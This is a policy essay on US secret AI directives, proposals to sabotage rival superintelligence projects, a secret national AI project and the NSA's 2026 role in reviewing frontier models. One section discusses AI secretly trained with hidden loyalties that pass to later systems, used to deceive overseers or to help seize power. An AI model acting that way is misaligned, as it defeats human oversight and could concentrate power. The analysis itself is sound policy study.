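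The White House may have met the deadline despite this silence, because nothing obliged it to announce a secret document. Trump had also ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and there seems to be no public report of that update either. The Pentagon published earlier versions of that policy, so the lack of a new one suggests a delay. The annex could be late too, or officials could have been following it since the summer.

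The status of Biden's annex is also unclear. Trump presumably rescinded it along with NSM-25, which would have left the agencies without an AI annex until the new one was ready. Rescinding a document does not declassify it, so the old annex remains secret.

### What a classified annex can and cannot do

An annex is part of the president's order, so agencies must follow it. A president can use one to assign tasks, set priorities for spies, forbid a practice or require White House approval for it. PPD-20, a directive on cyber operations that President Obama signed in 2012, ordered officials to "identify potential targets of national importance" for cyberattacks, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*. An AI annex could similarly order officials to list foreign data centres. They could draw up the list on the annex's authority alone, but a secret attack on one of the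 centres would still have to satisfy the covert action law or the rules for military operations.

A classified annex cannot lawfully override a statute, create a crime or spend money that Congress has not provided. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The same limit applies to secret orders. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law".

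An annex therefore could not, by itself, make it illegal for an American company to release a model. It could direct the NSA to ask the company for a delay, and direct other agencies to consider the company's response when they award contracts.

Secrecy also makes the legal limits harder to enforce. A statute required court orders for much of President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance programme, but government lawyers argued that his constitutional powers took priority. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a later surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages. An AI company would at least know that an official had asked it to delay a model, but it might never learn that the request came from an annex, and so might not know which order to challenge.

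### Who may read it

Officials need the usual clearance and a need to know to read a classified annex, and the White House can limit an agency to the parts that concern it. Companies have no right to read an annex, even one that governs how the NSA deals with them.

Members of Congress depend on the president to hand over the AI annex. In Trump's first term the White House refused for more than a year to show Congress NSPM-13, a secret 2018 directive that made it easier for the military to approve cyber operations. Congress then demanded access in the annual defence law passed in December 2019, and the White House let some members read the directive in 2020. Congress could demand access to the AI annex in the same way. Trump would have to sign the law, but presidents rarely veto the annual defence bill.

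### How secret directives have become public

Outsiders can request a directive under the Freedom of Information Act, but only from an agency that received a copy, because the National Security Council, whose staff usually draft directives, is exempt from the act. In 2009 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the NSA for NSPD-54, a cybersecurity directive that Bush had signed in January 2008. The NSA refused, and in 2013 a judge ruled that the directive was not an agency record because the White House had kept control of it. EPIC appealed, and the NSA released most of the text in June 2014.

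Another federal judge was stricter with the government in December 2013, ordering it to release an Obama directive on foreign aid. She wrote that the government was in effect defending "governance by 'secret law'". But that directive was unclassified, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified information, so her ruling would not require the release of a classified AI annex.

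PPD-20 became public much faster. Edward Snowden gave it to The Guardian, which published it in June 2013, about eight months after Obama signed it.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a secret directive from a gap in the numbering. FAS's *Still No Classified Trump Presidential Directives* reported in 2017 that Trump's first five directives were all public, but FAS's later list leaves the sixth entry blank. In October 2025 EPIC counted one unpublished directive from Trump's second term. Annexes have no numbers of their own, so outsiders would have had no reason to ask about NSPM-11's annex if the directive had not mentioned it.

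The executive order on classification lets people request a declassification review, but it excludes information from the sitting president and White House staff, so nobody can use that procedure to obtain NSPM-11's annex while Trump is in office. Classified records of lasting historical value normally become public after 25 years. That would be the end of 2049 for Biden's annex and the end of 2051 for Trump's if he issued it in 2026. Agencies can seek exemptions for the most sensitive parts.

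AI may give agencies a new reason to withhold old directives. In NSM-25, Biden told them to consider, when declassifying documents, that AI systems can extract information from partly redacted texts. An agency that took this seriously might redact more of an old directive, or refuse to release any of it.

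## Proposals of 2025 for sabotage threats and a secret national AI project

Nobody outside the government knows whether NSPM-11's annex, if it exists, covers sabotage of foreign AI projects. The idea has been public since March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that the United States and China would each sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate the world through AI, and that both would be safer if they planned for this. They called the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine in which neither side attacks because neither would survive.

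### Why a government might sabotage a rival's AI

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics, arguing that a country with the only such system could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way around their nuclear forces. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use the system peacefully.

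Only a large lead would be this dangerous. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the proposal early on in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, one of the essay's objections is that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow very quickly through an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". No country has yet tested whether a lead can grow this way. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney adds that even an early superintelligence might miss dozens of a rival's nuclear warheads, enough to deter the superintelligence's owner.

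A recursion could also harm everyone. People would supervise the research very little, so the country running it might lose control of the result. A government might therefore want to stop a foreign project even if it trusted the people in charge.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states have the means to sabotage rival AI projects. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable firms. Besides Stuxnet, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents the Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme.

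If a government expects rivals to wreck its project before it is finished, it has less reason to start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence also has the advantage of slowing both sides, whereas in a race each side slows its rival and speeds up its own work.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme in September 2025. Six months later the United States was at war with Iran, which made the comparison less reassuring. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons, so a similar failure there could be far worse.

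### How much sabotage it would take to deter

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible responses as a ladder. A government begins by spying on a rival's AI project, and can then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps are partly warnings, which give the rival a chance to back down.

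According to *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, the wider hostilities deter a rival differently from the rest of the ladder. Threatening to attack the project itself is deterrence by denial, because the attack is meant to make the project fail, while threatening to attack something else is deterrence by punishment, because the attack would leave the rival worse off even if the project succeeded.

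Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, saw a problem with relying on denial. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how effective denial would have to be to deter an attempt at superintelligence. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and an attempt costs 5. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, the attempt is worth (1 − p) × 100 − 5 on average, which is positive unless p is at least 95%. If the attacker also threatens to inflict further damage of 50 whenever sabotage succeeds, the average becomes (1 − p) × 100 − 5 − 50p, which is positive only when p is below about 63%. Adding punishment makes deterrence easier, but it also brings the two countries closer to war.

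The MIRI essay argues that sabotage probably could not come near either figure, because developers can return to a saved copy of a model and even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. In war games that its author played or watched, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed development but never stopped it. The author accepts that a few games are weak evidence about a real conflict.

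In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja make a more modest claim for MAIM. Even a government determined to build superintelligence might choose a safer method if rivals made clear that a recursion would provoke the most severe attacks. The government would also have to divert money from research to protection. These benefits are plausible but much smaller than preventing superintelligence.

### What intelligence agencies would have to get right

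Under MAIM, the agencies would have to find out how far a foreign project had got, tell the president whether it had crossed a line, and advise whether to threaten or attack it. They would also need to gain access to the target well before anyone decided to use that access. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that MAIM is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them.

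Detecting a rival's progress may be the hardest part of making sabotage threats work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold argues that agencies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in sudden jumps at any of a dozen or more laboratories, and a rival may spread false information to look weaker than it is. Spying can itself provoke a crisis, because a spy measuring a laboratory's progress looks much like one stealing its methods.

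An agency might miss a real breakthrough, or it might report a bid for dominance when a company has only bought a large number of chips for an ordinary cloud service. False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose Chinese intelligence watches 12 American laboratories, one of which has begun a recursion. Its methods detect a real recursion 90% of the time and wrongly report one at 10% of the other laboratories. On average, it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.1 false ones.

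Even perfect information would not settle when a laboratory's research had become "fully autonomous", because automation happens gradually. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris report that employees of leading AI companies said AI was writing as much as half of their company's code by February 2025, and that they expected 75% by the end of the year. No particular percentage marks the threshold, so a rival could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Analysts would have to choose a definition, and a president who wanted to act could press them towards a loose one, much as officials pressed for evidence of Iraqi weapons.

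Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right that dropping MAIM would not make foreign laboratories easier to observe. But a government that has already prepared an attack can act on a mistaken estimate within hours, whereas an unprepared one might discover the mistake while getting ready.

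### Who would approve an attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* is about relations between states and sets out no domestic procedure for approving sabotage, and the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja does not add one. They expect governments to be able to justify sabotage to their own citizens once people understand the danger. They also write that spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is the agencies' "mandate even in low-stakes situations".

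That is probably a fair description of how agencies work, but it is a weak basis for accountability. Spies and military hackers could have everything in place before any elected official had decided whether to adopt a policy of sabotage. The American laws on covert action and military cyber operations would still apply, but they cover individual operations and don't require anyone to approve the line that a foreign laboratory must not cross.

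The wording of such a policy could give great weight to an agency's judgement. Just Security describes a presidential memorandum that lets authorised companies carry out cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups that are not part of a government. The intelligence agencies bear the burden of showing that a group is connected to a government. The memorandum does not cover AI laboratories, but if a president wrote a similar rule for them, a laboratory could be exposed to attack because the agencies had found no evidence connecting it to a government.

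### Public threats and hidden capabilities

A threat deters a rival only if the rival believes it. Revealing the method of sabotage would prove the threat is real but, as Jon Lindsay argued, would also let the rival repair the weakness. Former operators told Harris and Harris that nobody knows whether a capability works until they have used it against a real adversary, so a government that keeps its method secret might be bluffing without realising it.

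Hendrycks and Khoja think the attacker can stay anonymous, because the risk of sabotage deters a developer no matter who is responsible. But the victim must still know it was sabotaged. Stuxnet's first effects mystified the Iranians, so the worm could delay their nuclear programme without deterring anyone. An AI company might similarly blame a failed training run on its own mistake. The opposite error is worse, because a government that mistook an ordinary fault for sabotage might retaliate against an innocent country.

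Governments can disclose some things without revealing their methods. Nuclear powers, for example, announce that they have missile submarines but hide the submarines' locations. A government could likewise publish its policy on sabotage, including the conduct it would not tolerate and the general kinds of response it was considering, while hiding which networks it had entered. But access to a network is easier to lose than a hidden submarine, because even a general warning may lead the rival to search its systems and find the intruder.

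The line could also stay deliberately vague. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Vagueness may well deter rivals, but it makes domestic oversight harder. If the president orders an attack without a clear line, members of Congress have no standard for judging the decision, and nobody can show that it came too early.

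Openness could instead come from inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them, which the MIRI essay calls circular because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot detect, and detection requires the inspections. The essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to observe, but the world would also have to delay many harmless uses of AI.

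MAIM also conflicts with the agencies' work of protecting American companies. It works best if each side's projects remain vulnerable to fairly mild forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if defences could stop covert attacks and hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore lists avoiding the very highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might adopt. In June 2026, however, Trump's directive on AI and national security told the NSA and other agencies to help companies protect their data centres.

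### How likely a standoff is

Delaney splits the prediction behind MAIM into three steps, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

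Multiplying the three gives about 25%. Small changes in opinion alter the result considerably. It would be 39% if each figure were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down.

The first step depends partly on what Chinese officials believe. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. The essay on an "intelligence explosion" that the party journal *Qiushi* published in November 2026 is some evidence that their view is changing, though the essay did not call for an attack.

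Delaney separates this prediction from the question of whether people should want MAIM to succeed. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much it would help researchers to have extra time to make AI safe, and whether one would accept a future that America and China share. People who disagree on these points could still support research into how to verify an agreement.

### A national superintelligence project

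A month after *Superintelligence Strategy* was published, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI described how the US government might build superintelligence itself. They had spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. American agencies do not spy on American companies, so China might know more about the laboratories' progress than the US government did.

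All the interviewees who were asked agreed that the project's electricity use would reveal its existence, but officials would closely guard its methods and major decisions. The Energy Department would probably oversee it, with support from the NSA, the CIA and the military, among others. Many interviewees doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research from day to day, so private companies would do most of the technical work while the government supervised security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

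Harris and Harris say that the project could not survive on defence alone and would have to include offensive operations against foreign AI projects from the start. Much of the report's material on delaying China is redacted in the published version, so readers can examine the proposed oversight more easily than the operations it would cover.

Both proposals involve sabotage, but for opposite purposes. Under MAIM, either China or the United States could avoid an attack by holding back. Harris and Harris want America to gain a substantial lead and keep it. A country that is sabotaged whatever it does has no reason to slow down and good reason to retaliate. Harris and Harris accept the risk of escalation but argue that the current race already carries it, since a rival would probably steal an American company's model and sabotage its work as the company neared superintelligence.

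They take the danger of misuse at home seriously. A political appointee who happened to run the project could end up with more power than any leader in history, and might use the AI to deceive the very people meant to supervise it. Among their remedies are:

- several independent approvals for major decisions
- regular checks that nobody in the chain of command is under threat or foreign influence
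- protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to report problems
- overseers who talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers
- the power to halt work after a serious security breach, or if the AI looks too hard to control or oversight is failing

The proposals borrow partly from the control of nuclear weapons, where officers have to balance speed against the risk of unauthorised use. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since an officer can only choose whether to launch a missile and at what target, whereas someone with a superintelligent AI could ask it for almost anything. They leave important questions open, such as how many people must approve a decision and which decisions count as major. They call for the project to answer to elected representatives, but do not specify which ones, or what those representatives could see and stop.

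### How secret control of AI could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, also published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger that AI could be misused to seize power. People who seize power have usually needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could do much of this work, and it would not refuse if it obeyed only the person seizing power. A president or the head of an AI company might then need very few human allies.

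They also warn that someone could secretly train an AI to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone, and that this hidden loyalty might pass to later systems the AI helped to build. They describe a second danger, that a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A secret national project would make this kind of sabotage easier. Because access would be compartmented, fewer people could notice a hidden loyalty in an AI, and an engineer who did might have no legal way to tell the public. If several developers were competing, Congress or the courts could use one company's AI to look for faults in another's, but if a single project had a large lead, there would be no comparable AI to check its systems.

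Harris and Harris reply in effect that the alternatives are worse. Private companies could also concentrate power, and a Chinese superintelligence would answer to Xi Jinping without any of the checks an American project might have. The risk from companies is a good argument for supervising them more closely. The comparison with China is strong only if an American project has those checks, and it would give up some of them if it kept its lead by hiding its work from most of Congress.

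Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would rather spread access among several institutions and build the AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, including its developers and the head of state. They also want independent auditors to search it for hidden loyalties. These measures would be useful even in a secret project, but the auditors would need access that the project's leaders could not withdraw.

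### Which checks could work

The proposed remedies would catch different mistakes, whether the government was considering an attack abroad or running its own project.

| Check | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Stop one official from ordering an attack or using the AI alone | The president may have appointed all of them |
| Members of Congress with access to the secrets | Question the evidence before an attack, and control the project's money | They cannot veto an operation under current law |
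| Inspectors general | Investigate misconduct and receive complaints from staff | They usually act afterwards, and the president can dismiss them |
| Lines agreed in advance | Give everyone a standard to judge the decision by | Progress in AI may not fit the definition |

Requiring several officials to approve an attack offers less protection when their judgments are not independent. If three officials each had a 20% chance of wrongly approving an attack, and judged independently, all three would be wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three relied on the same mistaken estimate, the chance could be close to 20%. At least one of them should therefore have separate analysts and a job that does not depend on the president.

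Members of Congress are the obvious candidates to review the evidence for an attack, because voters choose them. The Gang of Eight could do this in advance, and Congress could go further by refusing to fund an attack unless a majority of the eight agreed. A president might call that an unconstitutional limit on the commander-in-chief. It could also delay a response in an emergency, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months, which would leave time for a meeting.

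Inspectors general are better suited to overseeing a long project than a single attack. They could interview researchers regularly and compare their accounts with what managers told the White House. They would also need a way to contact legislators without permission from the agency under investigation, as the complaint that took nine months to reach Congress shows.

Agreeing in advance on when an attack would be justified would help the other checks most, since officials and legislators could then argue about the evidence instead of the definition. The agreement should specify what a laboratory must have done, how confident analysts must be, and what less drastic steps the government must try first. Congress could debate a general version in public and keep the detailed indicators secret. It would have to hold that debate before a crisis, while nobody knows which answer would favour an attack.

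## The NSA gains a role in judging AI models, June to September 2026

In the spring of 2026 US officials disagreed about who should test frontier AI models for the government. The Commerce Department's CAISI had already signed agreements with leading laboratories to test models before release. But *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that the administration seemed to prefer the intelligence community, and cited a Washington Post report of a dispute between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also supported the NSA, saying it "would be insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools, Defense One (2026) reported in May.

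### The order that Trump postponed on 21 May

A leaked draft of an executive order put the NSA in charge of a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. It let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. President Trump was due to sign the order in front of AI executives on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand.

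*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly told Trump that the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and slow American companies down. Trump said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, legal scholars, thought the draft was about as mild as a government response could be. Without it, they argued, officials would still get access to models, but through private arrangements with no stable rules. They accepted that the draft had drawbacks. A secret NSA test would help officials choose which companies got early access to new models, and nobody knew whether CAISI had enough staff for the reviews. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that developers once released six models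 within three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the period to 30 days. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

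### What the order lets the NSA's director decide

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 requires the Treasury secretary, the NSA's director and the head of CISA to build the classified benchmark together. The NSA's director alone then sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not have to follow their advice.

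Read strictly, the order lets the director set the threshold but does not specify who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. DiMolfetta understands the order to give the director both powers, which seems the natural reading because the order names no other official to make that decision.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model." It also warns that a voluntary scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, and that a government store of sensitive model details would attract spies.

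To see how the process should work, suppose a company plans to give a new model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else some weeks later.

1. During the summer the company asks the government whether the model qualifies, and testers run the classified benchmark.
2. The NSA's director decides that it does. The company may learn how the model scored, but only if officials think it appropriate.
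3. On 1 September the company hands the model over, and the government has up to 30 days to examine it.
4. The company and the government together choose the "trusted partners", in this case the banks and power companies that will get the model first.
5. The partners receive the model on 1 October, and the company chooses a date for the public release.

The company can decline to take part in the program but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman told developers in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. The designation carries no legal penalty, though a customer or an insurer might treat it as a warning.

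Suppose that on 20 September the reviewers discover that the model can break into hospital networks. The order gives them no power to stop the release. They can ask the company to wait, but it can refuse. However, the order's bar on mandatory licensing limits only what officials may do under section 3. Another department could still restrict the model under another law, as the Commerce Department did to two models ten days after Trump signed the order.

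### How the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June, with guardrails against some hacking requests, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

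Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the review framework, alleges that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

Press accounts differ on the letter's reasons. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in a story the Miami Herald published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Both accounts can be right if the letter named a danger but offered no evidence that these models posed it.

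An American company, which Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) identified as Amazon, had apparently told senior officials that researchers could get around the guardrails. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's research, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She said the researchers had found software flaws by asking the model questions any defender would ask, which it was supposed to answer. Moussouris was not a neutral source, since Anthropic chose to show her the research, but the government published nothing that would let anyone else judge.

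Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had to defend the letter at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had caused it and said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review, because the rules did not require one. For an ordinary export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments would have examined the application.

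The legal basis was also untested. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, and members of the House sent Lutnick questions on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)).

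On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Protect Democracy complains that nobody has published who these partners were or how officials chose them. The department lifted all controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. The customer's lawsuit then had little left to stop, so a court may never rule on whether the letter was lawful.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

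While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown quotes a 26 June announcement, evidently OpenAI's, in which the developer said it had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, would start with "a small group of trusted partners". The developer called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. GPT-5.6 reached the public in July.

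| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The commerce secretary | Two White House offices |
| How | A private letter with legal penalties | A request |
| Stated reason | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Preparation for the new review process |
| Effect | No access for anyone at first, then selected partners for Mythos 5 | Selected partners first |
| How it ended | The department lifted the controls on 30 June | Public release in July |

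OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to switch off its best models. A person familiar with the Fable 5 dispute told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result a de facto licensing regime. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the path in Trump's order.

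Neither episode shows an intelligence agency in charge. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of Lutnick's letter, so the agency probably did not plan the restriction. The NSA may have given unreported advice, but a civilian department and the White House evidently did not need the NSA to restrict a model in private.

Even so, people outside the government found out far more than they would have if the order had been classified. Anthropic announced the order the same day, though Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) observed that the government had not published it. Reporters then obtained the letter, a customer could sue, and a named official had to answer questions from both parties in public. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the hearing, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters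 to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

### The framework that only participants may read

The order required officials to design the voluntary review framework within 60 days. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited sources who said that only those taking part would get the details.

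People briefed at the meetings described part of the framework for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model would stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. The NSA would conduct the review with officials from other parts of the government.

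The White House also asked companies to submit models as close to their public release as possible. This makes Sacks's promise of no delays harder to keep. A company that shares an early version can keep working on it during the 30 days, whereas one that submits a nearly finished model may have to hold it back until they end. But reviewers who test an early version may miss abilities the model gains later.

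The framework excludes open-weight models, which leaves a gap in the security review. A check before release would be more valuable for these models because nobody can recall them after people have downloaded them, whereas a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did. The exclusion does less harm while open models remain months behind the best closed ones, and it protects small developers from a review they could hardly afford.

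*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Companies that have read the government's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models can plan their launches around it, while their rivals have to guess at its contents. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how, by September, a coalition from the left and right was demanding that the framework be published.

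The White House did not claim that the framework was classified, but according to Protect Democracy, an official said that did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. The usual arguments for secrecy do not apply well to the framework. The benchmark's questions need protection, but a list of deadlines, participants and storage rules would not reveal intelligence sources or teach anyone to hack. Officials could redact any storage rule that would help a thief and publish the rest.

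Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Days later the government produced 132 pages of records with nearly everything blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's cyber office still declined to produce key documents in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early December no public copy of the framework appeared to exist.

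### The NSA's request for "all" models

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased one. DiMolfetta notes that access could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, install a copy on government computers, or receive it to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these arrangements would give the agency information that an ordinary customer lacks.

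The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. It was already using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cites. Someone outside the agency should therefore be able to check how it designates models.

Kosiba said that people would always check that the agency's own use of AI complied with the law. That is a reasonable answer to fears about surveillance, but it does not address how the NSA judges other people's models.

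### One official as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch an error.

For example, suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and a model scores 58. A director worried about the model could lower the threshold to 55, and the developer would learn only that its model had qualified. If another body ran the test, it would notice the change and could ask why. The director might have a good reason, such as a new kind of attack that the old threshold did not account for, but would have to explain it.

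The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the government, already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST, the civilian standards institute, to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that an excluded company could see what it lacked.

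The assessors would not be fully independent. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, already pays for much of their work, and could drop them as it dropped JASON in 2019. A research centre would therefore be good at catching honest technical mistakes but less reliable if the NSA wanted a particular answer.

Defenders of the current scheme rely mainly on the NSA's expertise, which VandeHei considers unmatched in the federal government. They can also say that developers may stay out, that the director must consult civilian officials, and that no company loses a legal right when its model qualifies. These arguments were good on 2 June, but ten days later the Fable 5 letter made staying out much riskier, and Kessler then openly linked the letter to the scheme.

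On the public record up to September, the NSA met only part of the four-part test for a de facto governor. It had the power to set the standard, and nobody outside the executive branch is known to have reviewed how it did so. It wanted special access to unreleased models, but no public evidence showed it had obtained any through the new framework. The Commerce Department and the White House held the power to stop a model.

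### Britain's civilian institute

In Britain, a civilian body tests frontier models and publishes many of its findings. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the department for science and technology. In late 2024 it tested new versions of models from Anthropic and OpenAI for hacking and other abilities before their release, and published the results afterwards. It has also released its testing software, Inspect, so outsiders can examine and use it.

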